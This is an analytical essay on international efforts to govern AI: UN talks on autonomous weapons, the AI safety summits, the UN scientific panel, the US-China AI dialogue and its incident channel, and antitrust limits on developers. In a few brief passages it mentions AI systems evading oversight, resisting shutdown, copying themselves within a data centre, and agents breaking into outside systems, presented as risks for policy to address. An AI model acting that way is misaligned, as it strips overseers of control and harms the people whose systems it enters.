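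A second selection effect works in the opposite direction. Governments that already agree on a limit can write it into a treaty. They are more likely to choose a framework when they cannot agree. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argued that needing a framework is itself a sign of political stalemate, so any protocol is likely to be slow. A full list of frameworks could therefore make the method look worse than it is.

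The invented figures below show how large the second effect could be. They cover 100 disputes, half of them easy and half hard.

| | Limits reached by negotiating a treaty directly | Limits reached after starting with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 45 of 50 | No cases |
| Hard disputes | 1 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| All disputes | 46 of 60 (77%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

In the hard disputes, frameworks tripled the chance of a limit, from 10 to 30 per cent, although a government judging by the totals alone would avoid them. If people remembered all 12 of the frameworks that succeeded but only 4 of the 28 that failed, they would think that frameworks work 75 per cent of the time.

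Comparing only hard disputes would not remove the problem entirely. Governments that set up a framework may want a limit more than those that do not, which could explain the difference between 10 and 30 per cent. Researchers would also have to decide which disputes were hard without looking at how they ended.

If an AI framework agreement were slow to produce limits, that would not prove that governments should have negotiated limits directly. The success of the ozone treaties also does not show that an AI framework would lead to limits.

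## What do the talks on autonomous weapons show?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a framework agreement with binding protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 but have not adopted any limits on them.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. An army might launch a drone that searches an area for anything resembling a tank. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what such a weapon will hit, or when and where. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Governments agree that these laws apply to autonomous weapons but disagree on whether they are enough.

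### From discussion to a draft

The members have taken on more demanding work over the years while leaving legal force for later.

| Step | What the members settled | What they postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: mandate for informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016 | They would discuss the subject within the CCW | Whether to aim for any result |
| 2016: a Group of Governmental Experts | A formal body would make recommendations | What counts as an autonomous weapon, and whether it needs new rules |
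| 2019: eleven guiding principles | The laws of war apply, and people remain responsible | How much control a person must keep |
| 2021: mandate to work on "possible measures" | The group would consider specific proposals | What kind of document would contain them |
| 2023: mandate for "a set of elements of an instrument" | The group would write the main parts of one document | Whether that document would bind anyone |
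| September 2026: agreed elements | A definition and a list of precautions | Specific bans, and legal force |
| November 2026: mandate for the instrument itself | The group would report in 2028 | Legal force |

The 2013 mandate was for a meeting "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every government could accept that because it committed nobody to a result. Under the 2021 mandate, which United Nations (2022) reproduces, the experts already had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The members chose the word "elaborate" again in November 2026. The difference from 2021 is that the experts now have to elaborate an instrument, which in diplomacy means a formal document that may or may not be binding.

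The guiding principles of 2019 do not ban any weapon, so governments could accept them without changing their plans. They may still have helped. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records India's view that the new elements "build upon and concretize" the principles. But India wanted further deliberations rather than treaty negotiations, so it had a reason to present the slow route as productive.

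The 2023 mandate gave the group of experts three years, longer than it had ever had before, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the governments' proposals into a single draft and kept revising it. Diplomats call this a rolling text, and it lets delegates argue over particular sentences instead of each defending a separate document.

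Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, described how this worked in September 2025. In den Bosch revised one section during the week, and delegates discussed the new version on Thursday. On Friday they considered wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on how the weapons select and attack targets (their "critical functions"). In den Bosch later said the text had moved delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical questions.

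The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of its contents. The report defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without its operator's intervention. The definition excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. The report's precautions include limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and being able to switch the weapon off where feasible.

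Agreeing on a definition was progress, because a ban has to say what it covers. The American delegation said a definition had "long eluded us". But the need for consensus weakened the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC said the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support, but it was dropped from the final version.

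### What each side wanted in November

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and supporters of a treaty wanted it to begin negotiations on a protocol. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had called on the CCW's members to do so, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

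Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that members should settle their remaining disputes during the negotiations instead of repeating old discussions first. In September, Panama had suggested that the experts meet for no more than five days a year if they received only another mandate to talk. That would have saved money and made the process look less like serious work on limiting autonomous weapons.

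The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and update it more easily as the technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Russia went further in September, telling the preparatory meeting that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". It accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Russia could have let other countries write a protocol and declined to join, but it probably objected because a protocol could make weapons it wants look illegitimate and discourage other countries from supplying or buying them. India expressed a similar worry when it asked governments not to stigmatise the technology.

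Accounts of the British, French and German positions conflict. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists all three among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. In September France had said that the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards any mandate everyone could accept. Britain asked for a way forward with "broad support" and did not call for a treaty.

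Germany had submitted a paper with Belgium, France and Singapore. According to Panama, the paper mentioned using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. This suggests that Germany had not ruled out a treaty, though it does not show that Germany wanted one. France and Germany may have been willing to negotiate a treaty but not to insist on one.

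Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons and proposals for new protocols. He promised to run it impartially and to consult the regional groups before the conference.

The table compares the main proposals with the result. The last column gives the total number of meeting days before each deadline.

| Proposal | Document | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
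| Austria and six others | A draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2027 | 25 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2028 | 30 |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 |
| Adopted mandate | A text of undecided legal force | Annual meeting in 2028 | 20 |

The members therefore chose a fairly early deadline and the least meeting time. The elements alone had taken 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones. Writing the whole instrument in 20 days will be difficult unless governments do much of the work between sessions.

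### A conference without an agenda

The preparatory committee had endorsed a provisional agenda in September, but in November the members adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure. The final document does not name the governments that objected or give their reasons, but the dispute appears to have been over observers. Bot Mutiny's summary describes a protest on the last day over the exclusion of several non-member countries, during which Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. Egypt signed the convention but never ratified it, so it has no say in the members' decisions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that campaigners and observers could not attend many of the discussions.

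Because the members never adopted the conference's rules, they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the basic purpose of a review conference. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, found this disappointing at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties. The members still agreed on a mandate for future talks.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled from the first day and was not acting in good faith. They said US delegates, by contrast, were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny found no Russian reply in the Guardian's report. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The talks ended shortly before 5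 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

Under the adopted mandate, the experts must set out by consensus how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how governments should put those laws into practice. They must also consider whether the laws need further development. Their report in 2028 must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on 1 March. The members also formally endorsed the September elements and added one full-time post to the convention's small support office.

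### A significant achievement or a missed opportunity?

Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Their argument depends on the change in the experts' task. Switzerland had said in September that merely renewing the old mandate would not match the urgency of the subject. The new mandate goes further, because the experts have to write the instrument itself and cannot finish their work without addressing its legal force.

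Even so, the question of legal force will come up again under the same consensus rule. The experts need consensus to adopt a report that recommends a protocol, and the members need consensus to accept the recommendation, so Russia or the United States could block it at either stage. The outcome is far short of the binding treaty that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted governments to conclude by the end of 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Nakamitsu acknowledged the glass could look half full or half empty.

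The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Many states wanted more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters at the conference's mid-point. Two-thirds of the CCW's members is 86 countries, so a mandate for treaty negotiations might well have passed if the rules had allowed a two-thirds vote.

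Because the conference in Geneva worked by consensus, though, it could not adopt that mandate unless Russia and the United States changed their positions. Nothing in the accounts suggests that either was close to doing so. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quoted a diplomat who regretted the obstacles created by military powers but said that a protocol "remains a possibility". If the supporters had refused the weaker mandate, the CCW might have had no mandate on autonomous weapons.

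The critics have a stronger argument about delay. The longer armies buy these weapons and train with them, the more they have to give up under a ban. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers supports this point. CCW members adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers in war, and China, Russia and the United States all later joined that protocol. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

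There is little evidence that the earlier documents reduced the demand for a treaty. The General Assembly committee's vote came eight weeks after the experts agreed on the elements. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 members of the CCW. But supporting a treaty in a speech or a vote is much easier than joining one, so these counts are better evidence of demand than of what governments would accept.

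### Leaving the forum

Supporters of weapons bans have twice before taken negotiations outside the CCW. In May 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 122 countries signed the treaty.

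Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. The CCW's review conference of November 2006 did not agree to negotiate a treaty on them, so Norway started separate talks in February 2007. By the end of May 2008, 107 countries had adopted a ban in Dublin. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, which is how long the cluster-munitions talks took. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand helped lead those talks, and Peru hosted one of the conferences. All five therefore know how to organise a treaty process outside the CCW.

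CCW member states kept negotiating a weaker cluster-munitions protocol until 2011. About 50 governments then rejected it because it would have allowed weapons that the Dublin treaty had already banned.

The drawback of leaving was that the biggest military powers, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, joined neither treaty. Russia and Ukraine, which is also outside the cluster-munitions treaty, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Powers outside a treaty can also lead its members to withdraw. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Still, that treaty has achieved a great deal without those powers, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines.

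A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would probably be harder to check than a treaty on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one without changing how it looks. Governments might therefore doubt whether even the countries that had joined were complying. Japan says that rules need the participation of countries with advanced technology, but its neighbours Russia and North Korea both voted against the October resolution.

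Governments that moved the talks out of the CCW would lose less than this suggests, because a CCW protocol would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it. Those governments would mainly lose the military powers' part in the drafting, and perhaps some chance that those powers would join later. The blinding-laser protocol is a reason to value that chance, though Russia's conduct in November is a reason to expect little from it on autonomous weapons.

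The General Assembly is the obvious alternative to the CCW because it can start treaty negotiations by a vote. But the October resolution asked the CCW's members to negotiate, so the 163 states that voted for it were not voting to leave the CCW. South Africa, which wanted a mandate for treaty negotiations, warned in September against moving the subject elsewhere because parallel talks could deepen divisions.

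### Waiting for Geneva

The UN has begun separate consultations on military AI, which cover more than weapons that choose their own targets. The General Assembly called for them in December 2025, and governments met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported that most participants wanted a permanent UN process. Many favoured a working group open to every country and focused on practical topics such as how to design responsible systems.

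The United States voted against the consultations and did not attend, arguing that letting the UN decide the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. China voted for them and took part. Russia voted against them but attended, and said any dialogue should work by consensus and include all the big powers. Russia proposed holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission. The commission works by consensus, and American objections had already kept it from meeting formally in 2026.

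Just Security suggested that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part in a new process. The rule would also give each of them a veto, as in the CCW.

The consultations also provide some of the better evidence of substitution in these talks. According to Just Security, many governments wanted to know the future of the CCW's expert group before committing to a new process on military AI. Austria was waiting for the same decision before choosing whether to seek a separate process on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly. An unfinished process in one forum was therefore delaying work in others, even though it had not reduced the demand for a treaty. Governments that waited for the result of the CCW conference in November will probably have to wait until October 2027 to propose an alternative in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which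 meets every October.

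## What have governments' talks on advanced AI agreed so far?

Governments took 13 years to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and their talks about the most capable general-purpose AI models began only in November 2023, with a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Those talks have continued through three more summits, a new United Nations forum and direct talks between the United States and China. Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, which mostly does not cover research, the results are meetings, joint studies and broad promises, none of which sets a written limit on what a developer may train or release.

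### Four summits

At Bletchley, the European Union and all 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The host government also commissioned an international scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

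The governments came closest to agreeing on substance six months later in Seoul. In a joint statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named capabilities that worried them, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human oversight. They agreed to work with companies on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk without further safeguards. They hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in France. A limit on deployment needs such a threshold to define which models it covers. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

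At the Paris summit of February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, this time including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but the summit adopted no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance said excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and contained too little about national security.

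In New Delhi in February 2026, close to 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Most of it dealt with spreading the benefits of AI and sharing tools.

| Summit | Main promise by governments | Who declined | Nearest step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Study the risks together and meet again | No country that attended | Meeting date and agenda |
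| Seoul, 2024 | Work on thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit | China | Agenda with a target date, and the subject was a possible limit |
| Paris, 2025 | Pursue open, inclusive and sustainable AI | United States and Britain | Agenda |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Share tools and widen access | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary information exchange |

The commitments grew firmer once, in Seoul, and then weakened while the number of signatories tripled. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that reluctant states weaken rules when they help write them. But politics explains at least as much of the weakening. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and each new host moved the agenda further from safety.

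The missed target date in the Seoul statement shows the risk of setting a deadline without making anyone responsible for meeting it. Ministers had not given any standing body the job of drafting the thresholds, so no official had to explain why there were none. The missed date is less convincing as evidence that promising thresholds took the place of setting them, because a government that no longer wanted thresholds in 2025 would probably have refused them even without the Seoul statement.

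### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's work started with a promise to negotiate procedure. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, but left the terms of both to later talks. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led those talks for much of 2025, and on 26 August the General Assembly adopted the resulting terms without a vote.

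The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence, so they can report that a safety test is unreliable but cannot tell governments to require a better one. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every UN member, and companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

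These narrow terms let the resolution pass without a vote, but the United States still objected to the project. In February 2026, the Assembly had to vote to appoint the experts, and it did so 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under a consensus rule like the one in the weapons talks, the American objection could have left the panel without members.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Its terms called for a summary by the two co-chairs, not a negotiated text, so it could record governments' views but not commit them to anything. After the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the 2024 Compact. Over three years, governments will have agreed to negotiate terms for the Dialogue, negotiated them, held a discussion and begun consulting on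 priorities.

A slow start like this can still be worthwhile. If the panel's experts agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, later negotiators could use their measure, much as the test-ban negotiators of 1958 used the vocabulary their scientists had developed. That would make a limit easier to agree on. But the panel cannot create political demand for a limit, and the government that hosts most of the leading developers voted against the panel.

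In November 2026 the British prime minister called for a global pact to keep AI under human control. This is still a proposal, so it isn't on the scale yet, and where it would go depends on what "control" means. It could mean that a person approves a decision before a machine carries it out, that engineers can always shut a system down, or that governments decide how fast companies may develop more capable systems. A country could easily require human approval of decisions without regulating the pace of development.

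The pact would limit developers' conduct only if it required something checkable of them, such as withholding any model that resists shutdown in an agreed test. It would also have to overcome the disagreement described in the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi already uses the phrase "human control", so he might sign a vague pact that doesn't change what Chinese companies do.

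### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

Trump objects to global rules but has been more willing to deal with China alone. The table lists what the US and Chinese governments have announced.

| Date | Announcement | Who vouches for it | Nearest step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Formal talks on AI in Geneva | Both governments | Meeting date |
| November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in separate summaries | Worded as a limit, with no way to check it |
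| September 2026 | A dialogue, with the next exchange by November | Both governments | Meeting date |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Promise to set up a standing link |
| November 2026 | More cooperation on AI safety | China's written account | Agenda |
| November 2026 | People should take part in military decisions that use AI | Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary | Possibly a limit, but without a text |
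| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Promise to negotiate |

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold the Geneva talks. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) described them as the two countries' first formal talks on AI. The talks ended without a joint document, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

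There is no sign that the Geneva talks prepared the nuclear statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima six months later. BusinessLive reported that the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. They could still have helped by putting officials from the two sides in touch with each other. Washington had separately spent months pressing Beijing to discuss nuclear arms, but those efforts had stalled. The Lima statement may have been the one point on which both sides could agree.

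The September 2026 agreement is better documented. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the White House fact sheet. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" but had only "agreed to establish" the incident channel, which therefore still had to be built.

Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry listed the dialogue, the November date and the channel as part of an eight-point consensus. The two countries' accounts matched on everything the governments had to do next, though the ministry did not adopt the name "super intelligence", which it said it respected.

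They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the US-China dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A promise to exchange views is compatible with that limit, and a duty to report incidents might be too, since two governments can bind each other without creating a global body.

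On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would take the dialogue from setting a meeting date to the more useful step of exchanging information. Bessent also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

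### What happened in Shenzhen

Six days after that speech, the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, including computing power they rent in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's department wrote the rules with the National Security Council. The official leading the AI dialogue was therefore also responsible for a measure that China regarded as an attack on its AI industry. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate.

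Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official news agency's account, cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

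Americans learned what their government thought it had agreed mainly from two men's comments to journalists on 20 November. Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had claimed less a day earlier, saying only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

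Even the weaker remark was a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue may have persuaded him, but he also had a political reason to announce guardrails, whether or not anyone later wrote them. KJZZ noted that he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages and had just replaced the White House's cyber director.

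BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) made the stronger claim that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, which would suggest a minimum standard that both countries had to meet. The phrase has weak support, since it does not appear in Global Times' report of the meeting or in KJZZ's report of Trump's news conference, and BigGo Finance is a minor financial news site. Trump's own phrase, "joint guardrails", is safer to use, but it shows only that he expects to negotiate something.

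Bessent's claim about military AI is more specific, but he worded it several ways in one television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him as saying people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched" without a person involved.

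These versions would permit different things. Suppose a commander personally orders an operation and then lets drones choose their own targets for the rest of the day. This would keep the last version of the promise, because a person took part in the launch, but the drones' later decisions would break the first. In the Chinese account reported by Global Times, Xi spoke of human control over AI in general. The account does not mention military decisions, so it does not show which version, if any, he accepted.

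It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Korea Times had read the date in the fact sheet as a reference to the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI there, and they met the deadline if that conversation counts as an exchange of views. But reports of the trip do not describe a separate session, name any experts present or mention an exchange of testing methods. Going by Bessent's description of the dialogue, its main work had not yet begun.

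In their trade talks, by comparison, the two governments created a Board of Trade at their May summit and put it into operation in September. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported China's announcement that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and planned an early meeting of a working group on agriculture. The board's membership was also known. The two governments can evidently turn a summit promise into a functioning body within months when both want to. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

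The AI talks at least survived the new chip rules. China could have suspended them, as it suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over US weapons sales to Taiwan, but it protested and still promised to cooperate on AI. This is a good sign for the dialogue, though China also had other reasons to avoid a break. The Straits Times reported that China wanted to stop further export controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so.

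### What the incident channel needs before it works

The incident channel is the September promise most likely to matter in a crisis. The 1963 hotline connected two governments that each controlled their own missiles, but the first people to know about an AI incident will probably be company employees, and their government may not know about it.

Suppose an AI agent made by a company in Shanghai breaks into the computers of an American hospital. For a warning channel between the two governments to help, someone at the company has to notice the break-in, the company has to tell Beijing, and an official there has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report. A counterpart in Washington then has to answer, believe the message and reach the hospital before the damage spreads.

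Existing rules that require companies to report incidents to their own government were not written to help governments warn each other. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline guarantees that Washington would hear in time to warn Beijing. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour. These rules mainly concern attacks on the operator's own network, so they might not cover a developer whose AI agent had broken into someone else's.

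**A shared threshold.** Stan reported that, before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. That leaves each government to judge what threatens the other. Three specialists interviewed by VOA described the likely scope in more concrete terms:

- Paul Triolo, the technology-policy consultant, expected a warning when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
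- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

They were describing possibilities and were not drafting rival rules, but the differences would matter in a treaty.

| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Unexpected behaviour in research |
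|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No | Unclear | Depends on why the agent was running |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Only if it began in research |
| A model copies itself inside its developer's own data centre | No | No | Yes |

The first two incidents are real, and the others are hypothetical. The last may be the most important for AI safety, because it could be an early sign that developers are losing control of their systems. A government would also be least willing to report it, since nobody outside the company has been harmed and nobody outside would otherwise find out.

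A diplomat on night duty may not be able to tell whether an agent is still spreading or which systems it could attack next. Triolo told VOA that the technical specialists he had in mind could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sisson thought a message about an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly, so the specialists would also need a way to bypass the usual chain of officials.

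A useful warning might reveal sensitive information, such as which software flaw an agent exploited. The receiving government could use the flaw in its own attack before anyone repairs it. The sender would also be admitting that one of its companies had lost control of a product, and the recipient might publish that admission or use it to justify sanctions.

A rough calculation shows why this protection affects the other requirements. Suppose a government loses 3 units by admitting an incident and 10 by being caught hiding it. It does better to report only when the chance of being caught is above 30 per cent. Rules that keep warnings confidential might reduce the loss from admission to 1, and the government would then report whenever that chance was above 10 per cent. Governments would still not report incidents that are very hard to trace, so the channel would work best for those the other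 side was likely to discover anyway.

This assumes the incident is an accident. A government that had deliberately used AI to attack the other would not send a warning, and any denial it sent over the channel would be hard to check. The channel might still help after an attack by criminals or a third country, if both governments wanted to avoid blaming each other by mistake.

### A ceiling or a foundation?

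Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, which implies that all these requirements will be difficult to meet. But in the same discussion, VOA reported, he said that a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. He and Sisson disagree mainly about how much could follow. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

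Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Neither government would have to trust the other. For example, if Chinese officials explained a test that had exposed a dangerous behaviour, American developers could run it themselves to see whether it worked.

The events in Shenzhen support McGuire's view of the limits of the relationship. Two months after the September summit, the governments had still not published a definition of an incident or named anyone to receive a warning, and the United States had tightened its chip controls. At a news conference, Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The same article quoted Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, who thought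 Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China has little reason to accept a limit that preserves that advantage.

The view that the talks build confidence is harder to assess because the two sides have not yet done the things that would build it. Each side would gain confidence if it received a warning that proved accurate, or found that the other had been honest about its testing methods. A leader's friendly remarks are much weaker evidence, particularly when both leaders want to protect a trade truce. If officials settled the threshold during a dispute over chips, that would support this view, because they would be cooperating despite the rivalry.

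They may not have long to do it in favourable conditions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and the new US Congress takes office that month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were preparing to press for stricter controls on the most advanced chips.

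## What happens when AI developers agree on process before limits?

The chief executives of frontier developers could in principle agree on a limit among themselves without waiting for the US and Chinese governments. Since 2023 their companies have promised to test their models, publish safety policies and, most recently, hire auditors, but they have not agreed on a common limit on what any of them may train or release.

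### Why companies begin with process

Competition law makes limits the hardest subject for AI developers to discuss. In the United States, competing companies may not agree to hold back output, because customers would get less and pay more. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised one another to delay their next models by six months, a court could treat the promise as an agreement to hold back output.

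A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court told them to take that argument to Congress. Competitors can also use joint safety work to hide collusion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without a trial.

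Sharing technical warnings carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a shared limit. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. That statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. Companies can therefore take early steps such as sharing warnings with more confidence than they can agree on limits.

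Even public support for a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rivals backed him. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a new suit accused the four companies, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Executives who praise an essay have not necessarily agreed on anything, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep limits off the agenda.

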